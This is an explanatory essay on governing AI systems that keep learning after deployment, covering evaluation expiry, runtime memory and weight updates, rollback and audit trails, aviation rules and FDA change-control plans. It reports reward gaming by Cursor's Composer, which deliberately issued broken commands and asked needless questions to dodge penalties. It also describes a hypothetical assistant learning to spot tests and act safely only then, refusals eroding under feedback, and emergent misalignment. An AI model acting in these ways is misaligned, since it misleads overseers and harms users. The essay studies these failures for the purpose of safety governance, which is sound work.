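# Governing AI systems that change after deployment: audit trails, rollback, sandboxing and protected limits

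## What changes in a deployed AI system and what it would mean to govern it

An AI system built on a large language model normally stops learning before the public begins to use it. The developer trains the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input, then fixes the weights, tests the model and releases it. A growing number of systems keep changing after release. Some keep notes about their users from one conversation to the next. Some write instructions for themselves after finishing a task. In a few, the developer retrains the weights on user activity from the day before.

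Runtime change is a lasting change to a deployed system's weights, memory, skills or code that results from its use rather than from a new release. Engineers also use the term "plasticity", and researchers use "continual learning". Governing runtime change means deciding which changes a system may undergo, who checks them, and what people can do when one turns out badly.

### Why a test needs a fixed object

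Oxford researcher Fazl Barez writes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) that a model is usually trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed. The value of the evaluation depends on the freeze. Suppose a government institute receives a model M from its developer, tests it and reports what it can do and what it refuses to do. The report is useful to the public because the developer ships the same model. If the shipped model keeps learning, it becomes M′ and then M″, and the report no longer describes the model people are using.

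Models with frozen weights change in steps. The developer gathers feedback, trains a new version, tests it and swaps it in, and the model stays the same until the next swap. Barez acknowledges that outsiders know little about how often companies alter the models they host, so even with frozen weights, outsiders partly rely on the company's word that the model in use is the one that was tested.

A test result for one version of an AI system applies to another version if the two are identical, or if there is reason to think their differences do not affect the property tested. A frozen system remains identical to the version that was tested, so its results still apply. When a system learns after deployment, someone needs a new reason after each change to think the result still holds, and a separate one for each property, such as refusing to write malware or keeping one client's data from another.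 Some people doubt that anyone can supply these reasons quickly enough, and argue that a learning system's evaluations expire.

There is pressure to allow learning anyway because it is useful. A model with fixed weights lacks information about software libraries published after its training and cannot learn a team's conventions. Barez notes that it also repeats a mistake on the same code however often the user corrects it.

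### Three levels of learning after release

In a May 2026 position paper, *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three levels of learning by what experience changes in a system. With in-context learning, information builds up over the turns of one conversation and affects later replies, then vanishes when the session ends. Storage-based learning adds an external store that the system can write to and read from in later sessions, such as a chatbot's memory, an agent's skill files or a searchable collection of documents. Parameter-based learning changes the weights or the way the system's components fit together. A system can combine these levels, and stores and weights can change separately for each user or centrally for everyone.

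Pacchiardi and colleagues use "frozen" only for a system with none of these mechanisms, which is stricter than ordinary usage. A chatbot that takes account of the user's previous message is not frozen in their sense, although its weights are. Runtime change begins with the store; in-context learning does not count because it does not last.

Barez uses a narrower definition of continual learning that excludes memory, because someone can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from weights. That difference matters when deciding which changes to permit. The wider definition, which includes memory, still seems a better starting point for governance, because a line in a memory file can alter what a system does next as surely as a change to its weights can.

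One notation covers all three levels. Let z be the state of the system after turn t of session s: everything inside it that affects the next output, including weights, stored memories, instructions and the conversation so far. The system receives an input x, produces an output y and gets some feedback r from its surroundings (a user accepts a suggestion, a program fails to run). An update mechanism then turns the old state into a new one. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe that step in words; as a formula it would be

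z′ = U(z, x, y, r)

where U is the update mechanism and z′ the next state. The system draws its reply to any input x from a probability distribution, p(· | z, x), which gives the chance of each possible output in that state and for that input.

For a frozen system, z always equals z₀, the state at release, so the distribution of replies depends only on x. A tester who samples from p(· | z₀, x) therefore draws from the same distribution as every user's replies to x, even if there is time to try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. For a system that learns, the same test covers only one of many states. Two customers who start from the same release on Monday may have different states by Friday. Because the system's outputs partly determine what its users do next, each state also shapes the experience that produces the next one.

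The state is hard to measure because it can run to billions of numbers, most of which correspond to no recognisable feature of behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it in a behavioural profile of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests). They call the way this profile changes during use the system's behavioural trajectory, and they want evaluators to test trajectories as well as snapshots. Drift is how far the system's current behaviour is from its behaviour when last evaluated. They acknowledge that a profile can miss details, such as a memorised password or a new permission, that leave the general traits unchanged but can still determine what happens in a particular case.

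### What is in use at the end of 2026

Storage-based learning is widespread. Transformer's January 2026 explainer *Teaching AI to learn* describes the memory of Anthropic's chatbot Claude as a separate database, which the model consults much as it would a web link or an attached file. Coding agents, which program with some independence, also use skill files, which are instructions they load when a task calls for them. A skill file that an engineer writes is ordinary configuration, but one that the agent writes after working out how to do something is a runtime change. Both kinds of file may sit in the same folder.

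Retraining weights from use is rarer. The best-documented case is a narrow one, a model called Tab in the code editor Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day and that the company retrains it on which suggestions people accept. The company uses reinforcement learning, which gives each action a numerical reward and trains the model to take high-reward actions more often. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If users would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so training favours showing a suggestion only when p exceeds 0.25. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance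 rate 28% higher.

The company also has a mathematical reason to release updates quickly. The estimate of how to adjust the weights is sound only for data that the current model generated, so after each adjustment the company has to release the new model to users to get fresh data. A round took 1.5 to 2 hours, which leaves little time for the testing that precedes an ordinary release.

Cursor has since applied the technique to Composer, a broader model that edits code, reads files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. The reported gains are modest, with edits surviving in users'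 code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages falling by 3.13%.

Composer also learned two bad habits from the loop. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer was not penalized for broken commands on hard tasks and learned to issue them on purpose. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Cursor's monitoring showed that the rate of edits was falling, and its engineers changed the reward.

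It seems right to count Composer as a system that changes at runtime, though this is open to argument. The content of each change comes from use, and an outside tester who examined the morning's checkpoint (a saved copy of the state, which engineers can restore) would have missed the evening's. The argument against counting it is that each checkpoint reaches users as a release, after passing a gate (a test or approval required before a change takes effect). But a definition that excluded Composer for that reason would also exclude any amount of learning, provided the results were released every few hours.

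Other companies can now build such loops themselves. On 17 November 2026 Microsoft updated Foundry, its platform for building AI agents, to help customers create "learning loops". According to *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026), experts can rate and comment on records of an agent's actions, teams can test changes against baselines for quality, safety, latency and cost, and customers can apply reinforcement learning to supported models with their own data. Each improvement becomes the next baseline. If a team compares only with the latest baseline, small losses, each within tolerance, could add up and leave the agent considerably worse than the version that somebody first approved.

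As of early December 2026, no general-purpose frontier model appears to update its own weights through everyday use. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) found that no lab had released such a model, and treated memory features and Cursor's Tab as partial steps. No developer seems to have announced one since. In September, Patel (2026) asked Beren Millidge, technology chief at the model developer Zyphra, what might keep superintelligence from arriving by 2036. One possibility Millidge named, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, was a failure to solve continual learning.

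Elon Musk's AI company comes nearest to an exception. AIGazine described its general model Grok 4.20 as going through a weekly cycle of collecting feedback, learning from it and validating the result before release. If that description is right, Grok 4.20 follows the same pattern as Composer, but more slowly. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has since acquired Cursor, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor. One company now has both a frontier model and a retraining loop measured in hours, though training a model alongside a product is not the same as letting it learn after release.

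Research has gone further than products, to systems that change their own weights. According to Transformer, Google's Titans design places a small memory module beside a frozen main model, and the module updates its own weights whenever it receives surprising input. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a November paper from six American universities, reports an experiment that gave an open 27-billion-parameter model access to its main weights, its graded answers and the means to run itself. The model diagnosed a failure and edited the weights behind it without any training run, and its accuracy on unseen problems rose by 6.6 points. In one model family, only the largest model improved, while the smaller ones made no edit or broke themselves.

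Weight updates may also turn out to be unnecessary for most purposes. The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* considers the possibility that large context windows, good retrieval and better fixed models will together be enough. Most runtime change would then stay in the store, where most of it happens now.

### Four controls and one example

In an invented case, forty programmers at a payments company share a coding assistant whose base model has fixed weights. The assistant reads a plain-text memory file at the start of every session and can add to it. It also runs with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers can detach from the base model. Each night a training job retrains the adapter on the edits that programmers accepted or rejected that day. The assistant's state consists of the base weights, the adapter, the memory file, the company's standing instructions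 and the current conversation. Use leaves lasting changes in the adapter and the memory file. One Thursday a programmer notices that the assistant has begun to write code that connects to a bank without checking its security certificate, the credential a program uses to confirm that the bank is genuine.

An audit trail is a record, protected by the company against later alteration, of what changed, when, from what data and on whose authority. Here the trail shows two possible causes of Thursday's code. On Monday the assistant added a line to the memory file saying to switch off certificate checks because they fail on the test server. On Tuesday night the training job used 1,900 edits, including 60 in which the checks were off. Programmers had accepted those 60 because the code then ran. If the trail is complete and well protected, it establishes that both changes took place, but not which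 of them produced the code.

The company will also want to know whether it can restore the earlier assistant. Restoring an earlier state is called rollback, and here the engineers do it by deleting the line and reloading Monday's adapter from a checkpoint. If they restore exact copies of every part, the assistant's output distribution returns to what it was on Monday morning. However, the code that programmers merged on Wednesday stays in the product, and if the engineers delete only the one line, any later notes that build on it also remain.

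Isolation limits what a change can affect before anyone has accepted it. Engineers usually isolate a change in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can test it without affecting users or outside systems. If the company had first run each new adapter on a copy of its code, with no network connection and no real accounts, a faulty adapter could have damaged only the copy, as long as the sandbox stayed closed. But the trial might well have missed the fault, because the tasks in the copy might not have included connecting to a bank.

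An invariant is a property that must hold before and after every change, whatever the assistant learns. The company might choose "no code that skips certificate checks enters the product" and enforce it with a scanner in the system that merges code, which the assistant has no permission to alter. The rule then holds for every pattern the scanner recognises, regardless of what the adapter has learned. "The assistant never proposes such code" is far harder to guarantee because it is a claim about p(· | z, x) for all inputs and every state that the nightly job might produce. Testing can only increase confidence that it holds.

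Engineers who maintain models in industry have arrived at much the same list. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, call for logs of what changed, when, why, who approved it and how it affected later behaviour. They also call for a gate that checks for the risk of regression and a rollback that is ready to use. Their review of more than 20 industrial models in five fields found that practice varied widely and that developers rarely packaged these measures as a reusable procedure.

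People who accept these definitions can still disagree about how much runtime change to permit, and most hold one of four positions. Some would keep deployed systems fixed and introduce changes only through tested releases. Others would permit the kinds of change that a regulator or customer has approved in advance, within stated bounds. A third group would allow learning only in forms that people can read, isolate from the rest of the system, and remove. The memory file clearly meets this standard, but it is less clear that the adapter does. The most permissive group would let systems keep learning, including by updating their weights, as long as testing never stops.

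## The case for keeping deployed systems fixed

Developers who keep a deployed system fixed can still improve it through tested releases, including releases trained on records of use. Between releases, nothing the system encounters may change it permanently. The main drawback is therefore delay, because users do not benefit from a new lesson until the next version passes its tests.

The case for accepting that delay is that tests on one set of weights provide little evidence about another. An engineer who changes a line in a conventional program can usually trace which functions depend on it and retest those. Nobody has a reliable way of doing this for a large neural network. Most of the evidence that a language model is safe comes from trying one version on a sample of inputs, and a small change to the weights can alter seemingly unrelated replies. Under a freeze, nobody needs to work out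 whether the evidence still applies after a change, and anyone writing a model card, filing an incident report or bringing a lawsuit can identify the version involved.

A freeze guarantees only that the system in use is the one evaluators tested. It may still be unsafe, because users will find inputs that no tester tried. Supporters can accept this and still argue that a learning system has the same testing gaps and keeps adding new ones.

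### How an evaluation expires

Fazl Barez's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative follows an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot through six months of use. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Its test results go out of date even though nobody attacks it.

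Capability drift is one way an evaluation can become outdated. Some of CodeBot's users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons. CodeBot learns from their conversations, so it learns more about exploiting software, although nobody intended that. The finding that its help was limited applies to an earlier version of the model.

Updates can also weaken CodeBot's refusals. When CodeBot declines a request, some users push back, and many of them are annoyed developers or professional testers with a good reason to ask. If the updates favour whatever satisfies users, they will train CodeBot to give way after pushback, and over thousands of conversations it will refuse less. The problem may be worse than Barez suggests, because a criminal who gets working malware is satisfied too, so the updates would favour giving way even if half the people pushing back were criminals.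 Preserving the refusals would require something other than user feedback, such as a set of refusal examples mixed into every update.

More tentatively, Barez suggests that CodeBot might learn to recognise tests. Evaluators tend to ask formal, systematic questions, so the system could become cautious in response to such questions and lax elsewhere. Repeating the original tests would reveal new capabilities or weaker refusals, but not this change, because the system would still pass them. Freezing a model prevents it from getting better at spotting tests between evaluations, although it may already have learned to spot them in training.

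Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, and Barez notes that nothing protects it from being overwritten.

In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk given at several venues in 2025 and 2026, the machine-learning researcher Stephanie Chan considers forgetting less of a problem than it used to be, because large models have more spare capacity and developers can mix old training data in with the new. She asks whether solving continual learning "in the right ways" would make the safety problems avoidable. It might for problems caused by forgetting, but refusals could still erode, because a system that remembered its safety training perfectly could learn from its users that refusing is usually a mistake.

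### The price of testing again

Chan argues that current evaluations are too expensive to repeat continually as a system changes. Before a major release, developers run fixed benchmarks, have people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and write up the results in detail. The reinforcement learning that gives a model its desirable behaviour is also a large and expensive part of training, so a developer cannot simply redo it whenever later learning weakens that behaviour.

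In one of Chan's hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company runs its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Even if evaluations became a thousand times cheaper, testing every version would cost as much each day as 720 evaluations do now. In another scenario, half the world's adults have a personal assistant that learns continually about its owner's life, and testing would cost far more.

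The argument is weaker when one company updates one model for everyone. A single round of tests on a new Composer checkpoint, for example, covers all of Cursor's users. But a five-hour cycle leaves time for automated checks and very little for experts to probe a model by hand. Supporters of a freeze would release updates only as fast as testing allows, whereas Cursor's method works best with frequent releases.

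Frequent testing can also make the tests less reliable. A system that learns from everything it encounters also learns from evaluations, and both Barez and Chan warn that it may come to fit them. Engineers can reduce this risk by testing a copy and then deleting it, so that nothing from the test enters the next update. However, a developer who keeps only the updates that pass still selects for the ability to pass the tests.

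### How aviation regulators apply the view

Aviation authorities have adopted something close to this position. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting during use, outside the designer's direct control.

A designer of learned AI may record data in service and use it to train a better version, but each version must go through safety assurance. The FAA accepts in its roadmap that this limits how often the system can be updated. For learning AI, it considers qualifying each version impossible, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats that as a research topic and suggests that new regulations may be necessary, for example to require active monitoring or recurrent certification.

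The roadmap also helps explain why keeping a system fixed matters more for neural networks than for older software. Aviation engineers normally trace each part of a design back to a requirement. They cannot do this for the thousands of weights that training produces, because those weights do not correspond to requirements that anyone wrote. Engineers therefore have to rely much more on tests of the finished network, and the results apply only to the network they tested.

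The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more explicit. In November 2025 it proposed general rules for trustworthy AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. In *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, EASA explains that under the proposal "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Developers would have to train systems offline and introduce updates through controlled, documented changes, and systems in service would be monitored for deterioration.

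The proposal is not yet in force. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that public comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also published a draft of its technical guidance that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent. A developer can complete reinforcement learning before certification, so including it in the guidance does not by itself allow systems to learn in flight.

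In the previous edition of that guidance, EASA said it would initially keep machine learning, including fixed models, out of components at the two highest levels of criticality, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The bar on learning in service is one of several precautions taken by agencies that have little experience with the technology and describe their positions as provisional.

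The comparison is also limited because aviation tasks change slowly. Runways will be much the same next year, so a system that recognises them loses little by being frozen. A frozen coding assistant would fall behind because new software comes out every week.

### What experiments have found

The best-known failure of a system that learned in public is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users set out to make it offensive, and within a day it was posting racist messages and Microsoft had taken it offline. The episode showed how quickly hostile users can exploit a system that picks up material from them. It is weak evidence about present models, partly because the technology was very different and partly because Tay produced some of the worst posts by repeating users' own words on command, which a fixed chatbot with the same command would also have done.

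Later evidence comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a relatively small set of examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that ten harmful examples were enough to undo the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also found that harmless, widely used training sets weakened refusals, though less. Chan quotes this second finding to argue that the danger is not hypothetical. Chan also cites Jack Morris, who turned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b back into something like a raw text predictor by training it on a small collection of web text.

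In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

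This has some bearing on the payments company whose assistant trained on edits with certificate checks switched off. Training on insecure code could conceivably worsen the assistant's behavior outside coding too. But only 60 of the 1,900 edits that night had the checks switched off, whereas all of the researchers' examples were insecure.

In each fine-tuning experiment, researchers trained a model once on a chosen data set and tested the result. The experiments established that further training can weaken safety behaviour it did not target, which is the point the expiry argument depends on most. They offer only suggestive evidence about continuous learning, because the effects of many small updates from live use might add up, cancel out or level off.

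Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, came closer to that question by studying systems that improve themselves. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. Every model they tested that had trained on tasks it created itself scored lower on safety after that training. In one such method, Absolute-Zero, a model alternates between setting itself coding problems and solving them.

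The researchers also ran Absolute-Zero for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter models, measuring safety every ten steps. They found a clear downward trend, so the losses did accumulate for this kind of learning. In a separate test, an agent that operates a computer lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and its wariness of phishing sites after training on a curriculum built around its own failures. The models were fairly small, at least one of the two in the 200-step run was a base model without a chatbot's usual safety training, and no users took part.

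A personal assistant might instead learn through an adapter, one task after another. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) tried this with three models of about a billion parameters, small enough for a laptop. They trained a single adapter in turn on classifying statements by central banks, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems, with 500 examples of each. After each stage they measured accuracy on all three tasks and drift on a fixed set of reference prompts.

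Their measure of drift was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let p₀(y | x) be the probability that the original model continues prompt x with the token y, and pₖ(y | x) the probability after k stages of training. The drift on that prompt is

D(x) = Σ pₖ(y | x) · log [pₖ(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

summed over all possible tokens y. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and the researchers averaged it over the reference set. After the third task it stood at 3.3 for Alibaba's Qwen, 3.8 for Meta's Llama and 8.0 for Google's Gemma. With natural logarithms, a value of 8.0 means that the tokens the adapted Gemma favoured were typically about 3,000 times less likely under the original. Gemma's average accuracy on the three tasks fell from 52% after the first stage to 32% after the last.

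Training on arithmetic even left all three models worse at it than they had been just before. The training examples gave only final answers, which may have taught the models to skip the intermediate steps, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

Paula and colleagues showed that a few hundred ordinary examples can move a small model far from its tested behaviour, though they did not measure refusals or any other safety behaviour. Their results also give a reason to be careful about using drift as a warning sign. Across 18 checkpoints, greater drift went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68). The link was strong when arithmetic came last, but when arithmetic came first the correlation was only −0.29, which could easily be chance.

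None of these experiments followed a large deployed model through months of learning from its users. The closest case is Composer, which learned two bad habits that affected the quality of its work rather than its refusals. Safety erosion seems likely enough to plan for, but we don't know how fast it would happen in a product whose developers are watching for it.

### What a freeze costs

Stale knowledge is the most familiar drawback of a fixed model and probably the easiest to reduce. The model can look up the current documentation for a software library and use it during a conversation without any lasting change to the model.

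Repeated mistakes are harder to avoid with a fixed system. A team can write its conventions into an instruction file, but then someone has to notice and describe each recurring mistake, which is work that learning would have saved.

A freeze also delays repairs. If users discover how to get round a model's refusals, the model stays vulnerable until a new version passes its tests or the company puts a filter in front of it. The company can rush the tests, but the repair then gets less scrutiny than the version it replaces. The FAA describes a similar tension for models with frequent offline updates, where in-service data can quickly reveal a defect but the need for assurance delays the correction.

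Test results for a frozen system can also go out of date. The FAA warns that performance may suffer if operating conditions move outside the range that the designer first considered. For example, a chatbot tested on adults' questions might become popular with children even if its weights stay the same. The evaluation would still cover the right model but not the way people now use it. How far test results have gone out of date is therefore a matter of degree, and freezing a system prevents only the part caused by changes to the system itself.

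### Memory under a freeze

Memory is the hardest case for this view because it can grow while the weights stay fixed. Barez sets memory aside because people can delete a harmful document, but deletion helps only after somebody has noticed the harm. Until then, the original test result may be as out of date as it would be if the weights had changed.

Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model from Alibaba. The agent worked through a standard set of software-repair tasks for three rounds and distilled strategies from its experience. Adding these strategies to its context reduced its refusal rate for harmful code requests from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

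The agent's weights had not changed, and no attacker had planted anything in its memory. The experiment compared an empty memory with a full one, so it cannot separate the effect of the particular lessons from that of placing any block of coding advice before the request. That distinction hardly matters to someone deciding whether the original refusal test still applies.

In another experiment the researchers wrote the memories themselves, preparing 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback followed by a new request. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had worked before over the interests of users or the business in more than 60% of cases. In one, an agent giving medical advice reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Because the researchers wrote the histories for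 the test, the figure does not estimate how often ordinary memories cause problems.

Skills raise the same difficulty, because an agent can add them without any change to the underlying model. When agents in the study wrote tools and kept them for later tasks, they created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases.

Supporters of fixed systems could freeze everything that persists, so that memories and skill files change only with a release. That would be consistent, but it would remove features many people use. They could instead freeze only the weights, but they would then need a reason to treat weights differently. It could not be that test results go out of date when weights change, because the same happens when memory changes. Refusal rates measured with an empty memory are poor evidence about the same model with a full one. The most likely reason is that people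 can read and delete a memory.

Even if a deployed model can make no lasting changes to itself, its behaviour still varies somewhat because customers write their own standing instructions. Evaluators of general-purpose models cannot test every customer's version, so they test the model in a sample of settings and accept some uncertainty about the rest. A supporter of learning could ask why evaluators should not accept the same uncertainty about small, well-understood additions to memory.

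At the payments company, a full freeze would have made the assistant's memory file read-only between releases. Monday's note about switching off certificate checks would have waited for review, and programmers would have kept hitting the failure on the test server. The reviewer would still have had to recognise that the note, which solved a real problem in testing, was dangerous in code that connects to a bank.

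## The case for approving changes in advance

A regulator can review a change before anyone makes it. The developer describes the kind of change it plans, the limits the change must respect and the tests it must pass, and the regulator approves all of these together. The developer can then make the change without applying again. Supporters of this approach agree that changing a system can invalidate its old test results, so they propose settling beforehand which new results will be good enough.

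The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and some medical software, probably has the most detailed system for approving changes in advance. It uses predetermined change control plans, which manufacturers submit with their applications to sell devices. Each plan lists changes that the manufacturer may later make without a new application.

The main attraction of approving changes in advance is speed. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, expects it to stay largely unchanged, and generally requires a further submission for later changes (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found a median review time of 162 days for devices authorised in 2024. At that pace, a company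 retraining its device every month would have about five applications pending at any time.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA developed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The agency called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result every time for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan might produce a different answer in June than in May. Nearly all the AI devices the FDA had authorised by then were locked.

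The agency divided adaptation into two stages. In the first, learning, an algorithm develops a new way of behaving. In the second, updating, the new version goes into use. A manufacturer can put a check between the two stages, so the algorithm can keep learning without affecting patients as long as no change goes into use until it has passed the check.

Under the proposal, a manufacturer would define a "region of potential changes" around the original device and set out the procedure for making changes within it. For a change inside the region, the manufacturer would only have to keep a record in its files. As an example of going too far, the FDA said a manufacturer could not use a plan approved for software that helps manage healing scars to turn that software into a diagnostic tool for melanoma.

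The agency warned that it might need new legal powers, and Congress granted them in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to all devices, with or without AI. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a change consistent with an approved plan needs no supplemental application. The device must also be safe and effective without the change, which stops a manufacturer from selling an inadequate product on the promise that it will improve. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes a provider defines in advance, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes.

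Most AI medical devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. If manufacturers could compare a new device with a version that had changed under a plan, the standard might shift a little with each generation. In Section 515C, Congress therefore required them to use the older device as it stood before any changes under its plan. They can use a modified version only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

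The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and a final text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. The current version, issued under the same title (2025) in August 2025, keeps the plan's three-part structure. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding.

The agency has become more cautious in one respect since 2019. That year it thought a plan might let a device progress from spotting early signs of a disease to helping doctors make a definitive diagnosis, or extend it to a new group of patients. By December 2024 it held that planned changes must stay within the device's intended use and should generally not alter its approved medical indications, because most changes to those would be hard to judge in advance. Plans can therefore mostly cover changes that help a device do the same job better or with different equipment.

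### The three parts of a plan

A plan begins with a description of the planned modifications. The FDA recommends listing a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. Typical changes would be retraining on new data of the same type, accepting images from another make of scanner, or tuning the device for a subgroup of the patients it already serves.

The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data for each change and then retrain, test and release the system. It also sets the pass mark in advance. The manufacturer must keep the test cases away from the people and software doing the training, and should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original should reveal a slow build-up of small losses, which Microsoft's learning loops could miss.

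If a new version fails its test, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the change out, but it may test again if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. That is reasonable if somebody loaded a corrupted file, but it also gives a company some room to explain away an unwelcome result. Rollback comes up only briefly, in a list of questions for manufacturers to consider. One is whether they will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

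In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

The FDA illustrates this with an imaginary intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan is to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it catches) within a set margin of the original's. A retrained version that meets those conditions can go straight into use. If retraining also enables the monitor to predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

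That example depends on what the manufacturer wants to claim, so it leaves open what should happen when a system gains an ability that nobody plans to advertise. Such an ability may hardly matter in a patient monitor, but it was one of the main worries about the coding assistant CodeBot.

A manufacturer can also depart from its plan while making a change on the list. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different reference standard (the agreed way of establishing the right answer) from the one in its protocol, so it would need a new submission. Departing from a plan generally makes a device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

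If a manufacturer follows its plan, no listed change reaches patients without passing the agreed test. The test makes it more likely that the new version is safe, but how much more likely depends on what the test measures.

### Automatic and local updates

The guidance covers manual updates, in which a person reviews or decides something, and automatic ones, which software makes by itself. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates, though it regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go. In *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, Paulsen (2024), an FDA official, listed factors the agency would probably weigh, including how specific the planned changes can be when the algorithm adapts by itself, how the manufacturer will monitor performance afterwards, and how users will learn that their device has changed.

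With an automatic update, nobody reviews the new version before patients depend on it. The tests have to catch whatever a reviewer would have noticed, including problems the reviewer would not have known to look for in advance. This seems a good reason to require tighter boundaries for automatic updates than for manual ones, even when the training method is identical.

Manufacturers must also state whether an update will be global (the same on every device) or local (different for particular hospitals or patients). For local updates, they should explain which local conditions justify a change. A single plan could then cover a hundred hospitals with a hundred different versions, none of which the FDA would review separately. This would relieve the regulator of much of the testing burden that Stephanie Chan describes, but someone would still have to test each version.

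### Few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA granted the first plan in the third quarter of 2023.

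Almarie and colleagues got a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two counts are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the FDA authorised 28 plans in 2024 and only 15 in the other two years combined. The studies may have used different lists of devices or counted plans differently. On either count, the great majority of new AI devices have no plan.

Public information about the plans is incomplete. Dabek and colleagues found a list of modifications for 90% of them, so outsiders cannot tell which changes the FDA approved in about one plan in ten. For 72% of the plans, they found all four elements they looked for: the list, the protocol, the impact assessment and a scheme for notifying users. Of the 28 plans in the other study, 15 were for radiology devices.

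Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its makers updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The makers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and before releasing the new version, they checked that it was no worse than the original for particular subgroups.

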